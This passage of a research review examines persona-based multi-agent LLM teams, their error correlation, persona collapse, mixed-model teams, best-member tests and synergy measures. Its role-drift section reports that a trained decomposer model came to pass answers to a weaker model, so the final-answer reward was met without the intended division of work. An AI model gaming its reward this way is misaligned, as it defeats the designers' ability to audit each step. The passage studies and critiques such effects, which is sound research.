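*Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which models a team of agents on how doctors narrow down a diagnosis, measured how often pairs of agents failed on the same cases. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the error correlation was 0.690 for agents with the same persona and 0.648 for agents with different ones. With a Gemma-4 model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. The confidence intervals overlap for both models, so these small reductions are uncertain.

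If we treat the correlation as the share of questions on which three agents give one shared answer, the Qwen reduction would raise a team's accuracy from 61.5% to 61.7% when each agent is right 60% of the time. That gain would disappear if the personas lowered each agent's accuracy by even a fifth of a percentage point. Hu and colleagues measured losses of one to three points for small models on multiple-choice questions.

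*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used personas with more distinct attitudes: a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The table gives the error correlation for each pair on six datasets.

| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| HaluEval | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
| RAGTruth | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
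| SciFact | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| VitaminC | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| WiCE | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |

The advocate and the expert made mostly the same mistakes on every dataset, so a subject label added little. The skeptic's errors differed on some datasets, notably WiCE and SciFact, but that doesn't mean the skeptic was useful. An agent that doubts everything will add new errors by rejecting some true claims that the other agents accept. The agents also spoke in turn, so some of the overlap may come from reading one another's answers.

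Ferreira and colleagues found that debates did worse with three very dissimilar personas. To test whether the dissimilarity was the cause, they compared those teams with teams of less dissimilar personas, and concluded that the personas themselves lowered accuracy. They also tried a simpler way of making agents differ, sampling some answers with more randomness than others, but a majority vote did no better or worse.

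### Similar reasoning in different words

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) compared the written reasoning of three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, which played a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Each agent wrote a short chain of thought for each of 100 school mathematics problems. An encoder then turned each chain of thought into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

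The average cosine similarity between the agents' lists was 0.888, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Patel also calculated the effective rank, which is 1 for three identical texts and 3 for three unrelated ones:

$$\text{rank}_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell}$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the three lists stacked together, which measure how much the lists spread out in each direction. The result was 2.17, and Patel concludes that three such agents supply about two independent chains of reasoning.

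The effective rank adds little information beyond the cosine, because any three lists of equal length with pairwise similarities of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2. The "two chains" figure also depends on the formula. Using squared singular values, a common alternative, would give about 1.4.

A bigger problem is that Patel reports no similarity score for three agents with the same prompt. Texts about the same problem would look alike whatever the roles were, so without that baseline the score of 0.888 can't show whether the roles made the agents more or less alike, or had no effect. Patel acknowledges that the measure partly confuses a shared topic with shared reasoning. A second encoder gave a higher similarity (0.908).

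Patel also tried to use the differences. The agents read extracts from one another's reasoning, answered again and voted, and the votes of agents whose reasoning stood out counted for more. This method scored 87%, compared with 84% for a majority vote over five ordinary samples, but both scored 85% in a repeat run. Mathematically forcing the three lists to be unrelated did not help, and the method then scored 83% and 84% in the two runs.

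### Persona collapse

Long, detailed personas might be expected to do better. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested 1,144 of them, each combining 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in character, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They used three measures:

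- Coverage starts with a sphere around each person's answers, wide enough to reach a few of that person's nearest human neighbours. It is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona.
- Uniformity compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance between neighbouring personas. A score near 0.5 means a natural scatter, and a score near 1 means tight clumps.
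- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions the answers vary around each point.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched people on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, produced varied answers that almost no person gave. Most other models' answers clumped together, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not fix the collapse, since coverage and complexity hardly rose. Extra training on characters made it worse. Coverage was 0.47 for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for the version trained on literary characters.

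The personas had strong effects when the questionnaire asked about the assigned traits themselves. Qwen3-32B's answers under personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, and psychologists already call a gap of two "huge". On 131 moral scenarios, however, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

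That matters for agent teams because reasoning problems are rarely about the agent's personality. But none of these questions has a right answer, so the study doesn't measure errors. It also didn't test the large proprietary models.

### When training erases a role

A role that changes an agent's behaviour at first may lose that effect if designers train the whole team on its final answers. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) calls this role drift and demonstrates it in two small systems.

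In one study, a 7-billion-parameter "decomposer" model read a question with its supporting passages and split it into simpler sub-questions for a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model to answer. The training rewarded only a correct final answer. The share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% before training to 60% afterwards, so the weak model often only had to copy it out.

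In the other system, a "reader" must answer yes or no from a retrieved passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues swapped it for one that implied the opposite answer. The reader followed the new passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards (59% in the paper's table of final results). Ignoring the passage would give about 51%. Accuracy rose during training in both systems, so the change would not be visible from the final score alone.

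Their remedy uses a direct measure of what a role prompt does. For each possible next word $v$ after the text $h$, it compares the model's probability under the role prompt $s_r$ with its probability under a neutral prompt $s_0$:

$$u_r(h, v) = \log p(v \mid h, s_r) - \log p(v \mid h, s_0)$$

Training then penalizes any change in this difference from its original value. With the penalty, the decomposer kept its role, but the accuracy gain from training was 86% smaller. Final accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 55.0% without it.

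Cao and colleagues attribute the lost 86% of the gain to breaking the role. That share may be too high, because a penalty can also block legitimate learning. When they varied the penalty's strength, accuracy fell at middle settings and partly recovered, to 35%, at the strongest. A mild penalty improved both the reader agent's use of the passage and its accuracy.

If only the final answer counts, a strong model helps by giving the answer to a weak one, much like the generated expert profiles that contain hints. This becomes a problem when a designer needs the agents to divide the work, for instance to audit each step or to answer from documents that change.

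### Mixing models instead of personas

Agents that run on different models have different parameters, so their errors are more likely to differ. In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the models in several team designs while keeping the prompts and structure the same. They first scored 27 models on five jobs (answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating) in five subjects. Then they gave each job in a team to the candidate model that had done it best. The table compares the average accuracy of these mixed teams over the five subjects with that of teams that ran on a single model.

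| Team design | Best team with one model | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.7 | 66.1 |
| Multi-agent debate | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| DyLAN, which selects agents as it goes | 62.7 | 65.9 |
| The researchers' own design | 60.1 | 65.9 |

These gains of two to six points are more consistent than any from personas alone. But they may come entirely from putting a better model in each job, not from the models making different errors. The results also depended heavily on which models were combined. When Ye and colleagues tried five other plausible mixtures on mathematics problems, three slightly beat the best one-model team, one did slightly worse and one scored only 24.8%.

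They also report that mixing an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model raised the score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 23% to 70%. The baseline was weak, however. When every agent in the same team design used the reasoning model, the team solved none of the problems. That model handles such problems well in general, so it probably failed to write its messages in the form the team needed.

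Later work measures the overlap before choosing a team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) counts how many development questions two models both get right ($N_{11}$), both get wrong ($N_{00}$), or split ($N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$), and calculates

$$Q = \frac{N_{11}N_{00} - N_{10}N_{01}}{N_{11}N_{00} + N_{10}N_{01}}$$

If both models get the same 50 of 100 questions right and the same 30 wrong, and each gets another 10 right that the other misses, $Q$ is 0.875, a heavy overlap. If both are right on 40 and wrong on 20, and each gets another 20 right that the other misses, $Q$ falls to 0.33. Designers could run the same check on two personas of one model before adding a second agent.

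Different models sometimes fail in similar ways. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) correlated the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on several optimisation tasks. The correlations were between −0.45 and −0.20 on a molecule-design task, but between 0.38 and 0.50 on finding a short route through 100 points. Working together can also lose the benefit of whatever variety the agents have. On the route task, a team method in which agents refine solutions together produced routes about 5% longer with Gemini, and 7% longer with GPT-4o, than the best of several independent attempts.

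Agents running on different models also behave less alike than copies of one model when nobody assigns any roles. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) put different models into a group chat about a fictional project, such as building a food delivery app. Each model's prompt contained only its own neutral name and the names of the others. Two other models labelled every message for behaviour such as taking the lead, agreeing or giving technical detail. The average similarity between the agents' behaviour profiles was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model.

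The difference shrank when the prompts revealed the real model names (0.77), and it vanished when the system prompt was empty (0.89). El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone, found almost none of the behaviour, and took this as evidence that the differences emerge from interaction. That control is weak, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. The comparison group used copies of only one model, and copies of another model might have varied more. More importantly, El Kandoussi didn't measure whether the mixed groups did better work. Agents can divide up the conversation without improving the answer, as with the planner and solver roles that Yang and colleagues studied.

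### Brainstorming with varied experts

Brainstorming is the most natural use for personas, because different ideas are valuable even if the agents never vote on them. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of GPT-4.1 agents how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. They used a program to cluster the ideas by meaning, then measured how well the clusters matched the agents. This measure, called purity, is 0.5 when the two agents' ideas are mixed together and 1 when they are fully separate.

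When the agents worked separately, a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer scored 0.74, and a dentist and an iOS engineer scored 0.80. Two generalists scored 0.53, and a doctor and a nurse scored 0.50. So personas from distant fields produced different ideas.

However, the generalists' ideas covered a wider range of themes. Straub and colleagues sorted the ideas into themes and calculated the entropy of each agent's list, which is higher when ideas spread more evenly over more themes. Working separately, the doctor and the engineer scored 2.41 and 2.62, while the generalists scored 3.16 and 2.73. When each pair's ideas are combined, the published counts give about 2.8 for the doctor and the engineer and 3.2 for the generalists. The experts were easier to tell apart because each stayed close to a speciality, but together they covered a narrower range. The two pairs had separate lists of themes,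 though, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined the themes.

Straub and colleagues also report that the experts' ideas scored higher for novelty and depth. The judges were four GPT-5 agents, two of which had the same personas as the team they were grading, a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer. An agent with a doctor persona may well prefer ideas that sound like a doctor's. The results therefore support using personas to steer a discussion towards chosen fields, but not using them to widen it.

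### Changing the team's personality

Personality prompts can change how agents talk to one another much more than what they get done. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) made every member of a team disagreeable, with prompts such as "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". In GPT-4o coding teams, the share of messages that questioned, disagreed or proposed something, rather than accepted a teammate's point, rose from 44% to 93%.

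The table shows how many milestones each team reached on coding and research tasks, as judged by a model. The "blunt" prompt described the agents as direct, independent-minded and skeptical of consensus, without the hostile adjectives.

| Model | Coding, no personality | Coding, hostile | Coding, blunt | Research, no personality | Research, hostile | Research, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
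| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

Hostility did the most damage in research, where teams produced free text. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that it harms coding teams less because a program has to run however rudely the agents speak to one another. This explanation fits the results, but the coding test had only five tasks, and only Grok-3's drop there was significant. Much of GPT-4o's loss in research came from the hostile wording, since the blunt version recovered most of it.

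Agents given the hostile prompt also rarely agreed on a price. When GPT-4o agents bargained as buyer and seller, they reached a deal 37% of the time with no personality, 1% when hostile, 16% when blunt and 71% when told to be very agreeable. A higher deal rate doesn't necessarily mean better bargaining, because a buyer can reach a deal by overpaying.

The agents in each of these teams shared one personality. A pilot came closer to testing a useful dissenter by placing a single hostile agent in an otherwise ordinary team, in one of three speaking positions. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that a challenger who speaks first can match or slightly exceed an ordinary team, but their figures don't support "exceed". Across three models, two kinds of task and three positions, all 18 averages were below the ordinary team's, and the closest was 10.90 milestones against 11.05.

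*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found a case where a disagreeable agent does help. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. Among the disagreements that either side won, the stronger agent's original answer won 58.8% when that agent spoke last and 79.8% when it spoke first. The team's accuracy was also higher when the stronger agent spoke first, at 68.8% compared with 66.4%.

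When the stronger agent spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its share of wins by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Prompting it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The less agreeable personality gave more weight to the agent most likely to be right, so this approach works only if the designer knows which agent that is. Letting that agent speak first, without a personality prompt, produced a larger gain.

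### When identity outweighs the evidence

A persona can also lead an agent to ignore information in its prompt. In *When Personas Override Payoffs*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) built a game in which an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen each chose between a green action and a selfish one. They tested whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own action. The payoffs made the all-selfish outcome the equilibrium in 12 economic scenarios and the all-green outcome the equilibrium in 41 environmental scenarios.

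With personas and visible payoffs, none of the four small models ever reached the equilibrium in the economic scenarios. Without personas, Qwen-32B reached it 90% of the time and Qwen-7B 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models stayed at zero. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress strategic reasoning. Qwen-32B's results in both kinds of scenario, with visible payoffs, complicate that:

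| Scenarios | Equilibrium reached, with personas | Equilibrium reached, without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Environmental | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| All | 57.7% | 33.2% |

If the model reasoned better without personas, it should have improved in both. Instead, it seems to have swapped a bias towards green actions for a bias towards selfish ones. The personas also produced little variety. In the environmental scenarios with hidden payoffs, Llama and Mistral ended in the all-green outcome every time, so the industrialist made the same choice as the activist.

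Personas can also affect whose answer a group adopts. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) gave agents demographic identities and had them solve problems together and try to persuade one another. Agents trusted the opinions of male and White personas less, and agents with those personas insisted less on their own views. Agents conformed more to teammates who shared their persona. These biases persisted across models, group sizes and numbers of rounds.

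Demographic details are unlikely to improve answers enough to make up for the bias towards similar teammates. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that single agents given one demographic attribute gained 1.8 points on average over agents with no persona, but agents given four attributes lost 0.9. In a debate, the bias could do more harm than that. If two agents with the same identity start with the same wrong answer, a third agent with that identity is more likely to join them, and the wrong answer then gets three votes.

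## Measuring whether a team has synergy

Differences between agents matter only if the team uses them. Researchers test for this in two ways, and a team can pass one test and fail the other. The first test compares scores to check whether the team beats its best member, which is the bar for strong synergy. The second measures information to check whether the agents' combined behaviour predicts something that no single agent's behaviour predicts.

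### Does the team beat its best member?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough best-member test on teams of agents. Each team had four agents with no assigned roles. The agents answered alone, discussed the problem for four rounds in random order, and then answered again. The majority answer counted as the team's.

Some of the tasks came from research on human groups. Agents ranked 15 items by their value for surviving on the Moon or at sea, or ranked four candidates for student president. The agents were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one agent in each team, the expert, received the information needed for a good ranking. The table gives the average error, where a ranking's error is the total number of places its items were out of position.

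| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams matched or beat their average member but did much worse than the expert. Telling the teams who the expert was hardly helped on the survival tasks, even though the prompt told everyone to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for a clear reason. Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion didn't hurt performance when everyone had the same information.

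The other agents hurt the team by bargaining with the expert. In one Moon discussion, an agent wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert objected that the spacesuits already controlled temperature, and another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more had larger gaps to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more had smaller gaps. These are only correlations, but a causal link is plausible because, under the voting rule, a team whose members all copy the expert must return the expert's ranking.

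On the Moon task, an automatic prompt optimiser cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8 by telling agents to copy the expert exactly, but the expert alone still did better, at 13.6. Teams of eight also fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four. Because the agents tended to average their views, an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

In another version, each agent held a different part of the expert information, and the team was compared with one agent that held all of it. This comparison measures how much performance drops when the information is divided. It isn't a best-member test, because no member of the team had all the information. HiddenBench, a benchmark of such tasks, has the same design. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that, across 15 models, groups with divided information scored 30.1% and a single agent with all of it scored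 80.7%.

### Which bar did the teams miss?

Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five benchmarks to teams of four different models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any member got it right alone.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote, no discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Any member right |
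|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

The paper's teams did not show strong synergy, but on most benchmarks they roughly kept up with their best member. Teams that did not know who the expert was scored between half a point and two points below the best single model on four benchmarks, which is too little to distinguish from a tie on 100 questions. They clearly lost only on MATH-500. The paper's headline result, that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, comes from the same teams, but those gaps are relative to the table's last column.

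Counting a question as correct whenever any member answers it correctly sets a very high bar for a team. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time, and no discussion could reveal which one. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses this bar as the highest of three levels, above beating a single agent and beating a majority vote with the same computation. Its groups reached the highest level, and they did so with less than half the tokens when their way of organising themselves was written into a prompt, though that comparison was only descriptive.

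The teams in Pappu and colleagues' study beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks when the prompt named an expert. This isn't synergy either, because the experimenters chose the expert separately for each question, naming a model that had answered correctly whenever there was one. The name was therefore a strong hint about the answer. More strikingly, the teams often failed to use the hint.

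Discussion beat a plain majority vote on every benchmark, by 2 to 14 points. The lead was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%, so the weaker models could outvote the strongest one. The discussing teams also used more computation than the voting teams.

Pappu and colleagues advise designers to specify roles explicitly, but none of their teams had roles. A team in which the expert had the final say might have closed the gap, but they didn't test one.

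A team can also fail a best-member test for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Superminds Test* (2026) put 2,158 questions to MoltBook, a platform where AI agents post and comment. The agents' joint accuracy was 0.14%, compared with 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. But 98.4% of the posts got no comments, so the low score mostly reflects agents ignoring the questions.

### Information that exists only jointly

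The other kind of test starts from an example in which two fair coins are tossed and the result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or. Anyone who sees only one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing the result, so neither coin alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it. If two agents each saw one coin, neither could do better than chance on its own, but once one told the other what it saw, the team could always answer correctly.

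Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, turned this idea into a general method, partial information decomposition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be what two agents know or do, and let $Y$ be the thing to predict. The method splits the information that the agents jointly have about $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

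- Redundant information (Red) is available from either agent. If both saw the same coin and the answer depends only on that coin, all the information is redundant.
- Unique information ($\text{Un}_1$ or $\text{Un}_2$) is available from one agent and not the other.
- Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both together, as in exclusive-or.

Mutual information alone can't determine the size of each part. Measuring what each agent knows about $Y$ separately and what the two know together gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part themselves, usually redundancy. A simple choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

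That definition counts the benefit of a second independent sample as synergy, even though majority voting provides the same benefit without any collaboration. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, without exchanging messages, and are each right 60% of the time. Each answer carries about 0.029 bits of information about the truth, and the pair carries 0.057. Redundancy is then 0.029 bits and unique information is zero, which leaves 0.028 bits of synergy.

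### The practical criterion

The number of parts grows so fast with the number of agents that a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a shortcut, which later work calls the practical criterion. Let $V$ be some property of the whole group now, such as the sum of the agents' guesses, and let $V'$ be the same property $\ell$ steps later. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be what each of the $n$ agents does now. The score is

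$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\, I(A_1; V') + I(A_2; V') + \dots + I(A_n; V') \,\big]$$

The measure is how well the group's present state predicts its state $\ell$ steps later, minus how well each agent's present behaviour predicts that later group state. If the result is positive, the prediction depends on the agents jointly.

One of the paper's examples is a row of random bits whose parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to stay the same from one step to the next. If parity stays the same 90% of the time, the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. No single bit in the row gives any information about the next parity, so the score is 0.53.

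The criterion can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If ten agents all copy the same perfectly predictable one-bit signal, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the shared information back. In this example, the paper's first correction adds nine bits and gives zero, which is right because the copies have no synergy. Without a correction, we can learn little about a large team from a negative score.

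A positive score doesn't show that the agents interacted, either. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) studies particles that move at random along a line. By its formulas, the average position of ten particles that never affect one another gives 0.50 bits of information about its own later value when the elapsed time doubles. The amounts that the ten particles' positions each give about that later average add up to 0.37 bits, so the score is +0.13. The average depends on all ten particles, even though nothing coordinates them.

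### Ten agents and a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to teams of agents and varied their personas. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents there were.

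Identical agents tend to get stuck on this game. If the target is 137 and all ten guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all move to 14, it is 140. The group wins only if some agents guess higher than others, for example seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
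- Persona: each agent also got a short biography, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- Persona plus instruction: the prompt also told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

The personas made agents consistently different from one another. More groups had members who kept guessing above or below an equal share of the target, or who changed their guesses at different rates. Adding the instruction increased these differences.

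Only the added instruction produced coordination aimed at the target. Riedl measured this by how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure was about zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly above zero with the instruction ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$). However, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the coordination came mostly from agents aligning with the same signal rather than from three-way synergy.

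The instruction is also close to an explicit request for complementary guesses, so it is closer to a procedure than an identity. No condition included the instruction without personas, so the personas may have been unnecessary.

None of this made the GPT-4.1 groups win significantly more often. Riedl also tried four other models, with 100 groups per condition. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target. One model has a figure of 5.5%, which implies a different number of groups.

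| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas raised the success rate for every model, and the gains of 15 and 20 points would be unusual if personas had no effect. Adding the instruction then lowered the rate for three of the four models. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning in loops about what the others might be doing, and Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess when that happened. The smallest model's weak results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim that synergy appears only in models about as capable as GPT-4.

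The content of the personas didn't seem to matter. In the main experiment, no particular persona affected success, and neither did the variety of personas in a group, though that variety differed little between groups. The personas may have helped mainly by stopping ten copies of the model from making the same guess. Randomness helped in the same way in an earlier trial, where raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

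### Did synergy help the groups win?

Riedl then tested whether a group's synergy and redundancy predicted success. Neither did on its own, but their interaction did (0.24, $p = 0.014$). For each additional unit of redundancy, a unit of synergy multiplied the odds of winning by a further 1.27. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs agents who pursue the same goal, which shows up as redundancy, and who contribute different things towards it, which shows up as synergy.

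The evidence for this is correlational because the experiment randomly assigned prompts, not levels of synergy. A further analysis of whether the instruction raised success by raising synergy gave a borderline result ($p = 0.053$).

The study doesn't compare the teams with a lone agent, and Riedl says it wasn't meant to. A lone agent that could name the total itself, from 0 to 500, would find the game easy, because halving the range each time would reach any target in at most nine guesses. The game is hard only because ten agents have to reach the total together without talking. It is also the only task in the study, so the results may not carry over to reasoning problems, where agents can read one another's work and one agent may already know the answer.

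### Should claims of emergence rest on these measures?

Researchers use "synergy" for ensemble gains, for interactions inside a network and for what people achieve with AI help, so their claims are hard to compare or refute. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that, in all these cases, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Unlike a comparison with the team's best member, this condition can apply to a task that no single agent could attempt.

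The condition depends on estimates, and agent teams produce little data to make them from. Riedl's analysis of success used the first ten rounds of each game, which give nine steps from one round to the next. Even with guesses sorted into just two categories, a pair of agents has four possible present states and four possible next states, or 16 combinations. Nine observations can't cover all 16, and sparse counts tend to inflate estimates of information. Riedl corrected for this in several ways, including comparison with shuffled data, and used the median over all pairs in a group.

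The results still depended on the corrections, and two analyses gave opposite answers about which groups had synergy. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and removed straight-line trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy between pairs and the groups with the instruction did not ($p = 0.991$). When the baseline was instead a simulated agent that only halves the range, only the groups with the instruction showed synergy ($p = 0.025$). Riedl prefers the second analysis as the stricter one.

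The practical criterion also gave puzzling results. About 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups passed it individually at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined test gave a p-value below $10^{-16}$. For Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% passed and the combined p-value was 1. After correction for bias, the evidence for synergy was strongest in the plain groups, whose agents had identical prompts, and weakest in the groups with the instruction.

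The choice of redundancy measure is a deeper problem. Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's definition, which *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised. Suppose two agents each independently repeat their own random choice, 0 or 1, and we want to predict the pair of next choices. Each agent supplies one bit, about its own choice. Williams and Beer's definition compares only how much information each agent supplies, not what it is about, so it counts one bit as shared and, to bring the total to two, one bit as synergy. Riedl's test for pairs of agents has this form. Comparing the results with shuffled data removes the false synergy only if the shuffling preserves each agent's own habits.

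Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three sources, no measure can at once meet Williams and Beer's requirements, avoid negative parts, and treat independent sources like these as sharing no information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many competing measures and finds no unique way to build the decomposition.

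Riedl and Rosas accept most of these points. They want researchers to state which measure they used, check the result with a second one, and test their software on simple cases such as exclusive-or, where the right answer is known. They also recommend comparing a large system with a random one of the same size. This comparison is useful because, according to *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), synergy is common in large systems in general. Finding some in a team of agents therefore does not by itself show that the team is well organised.
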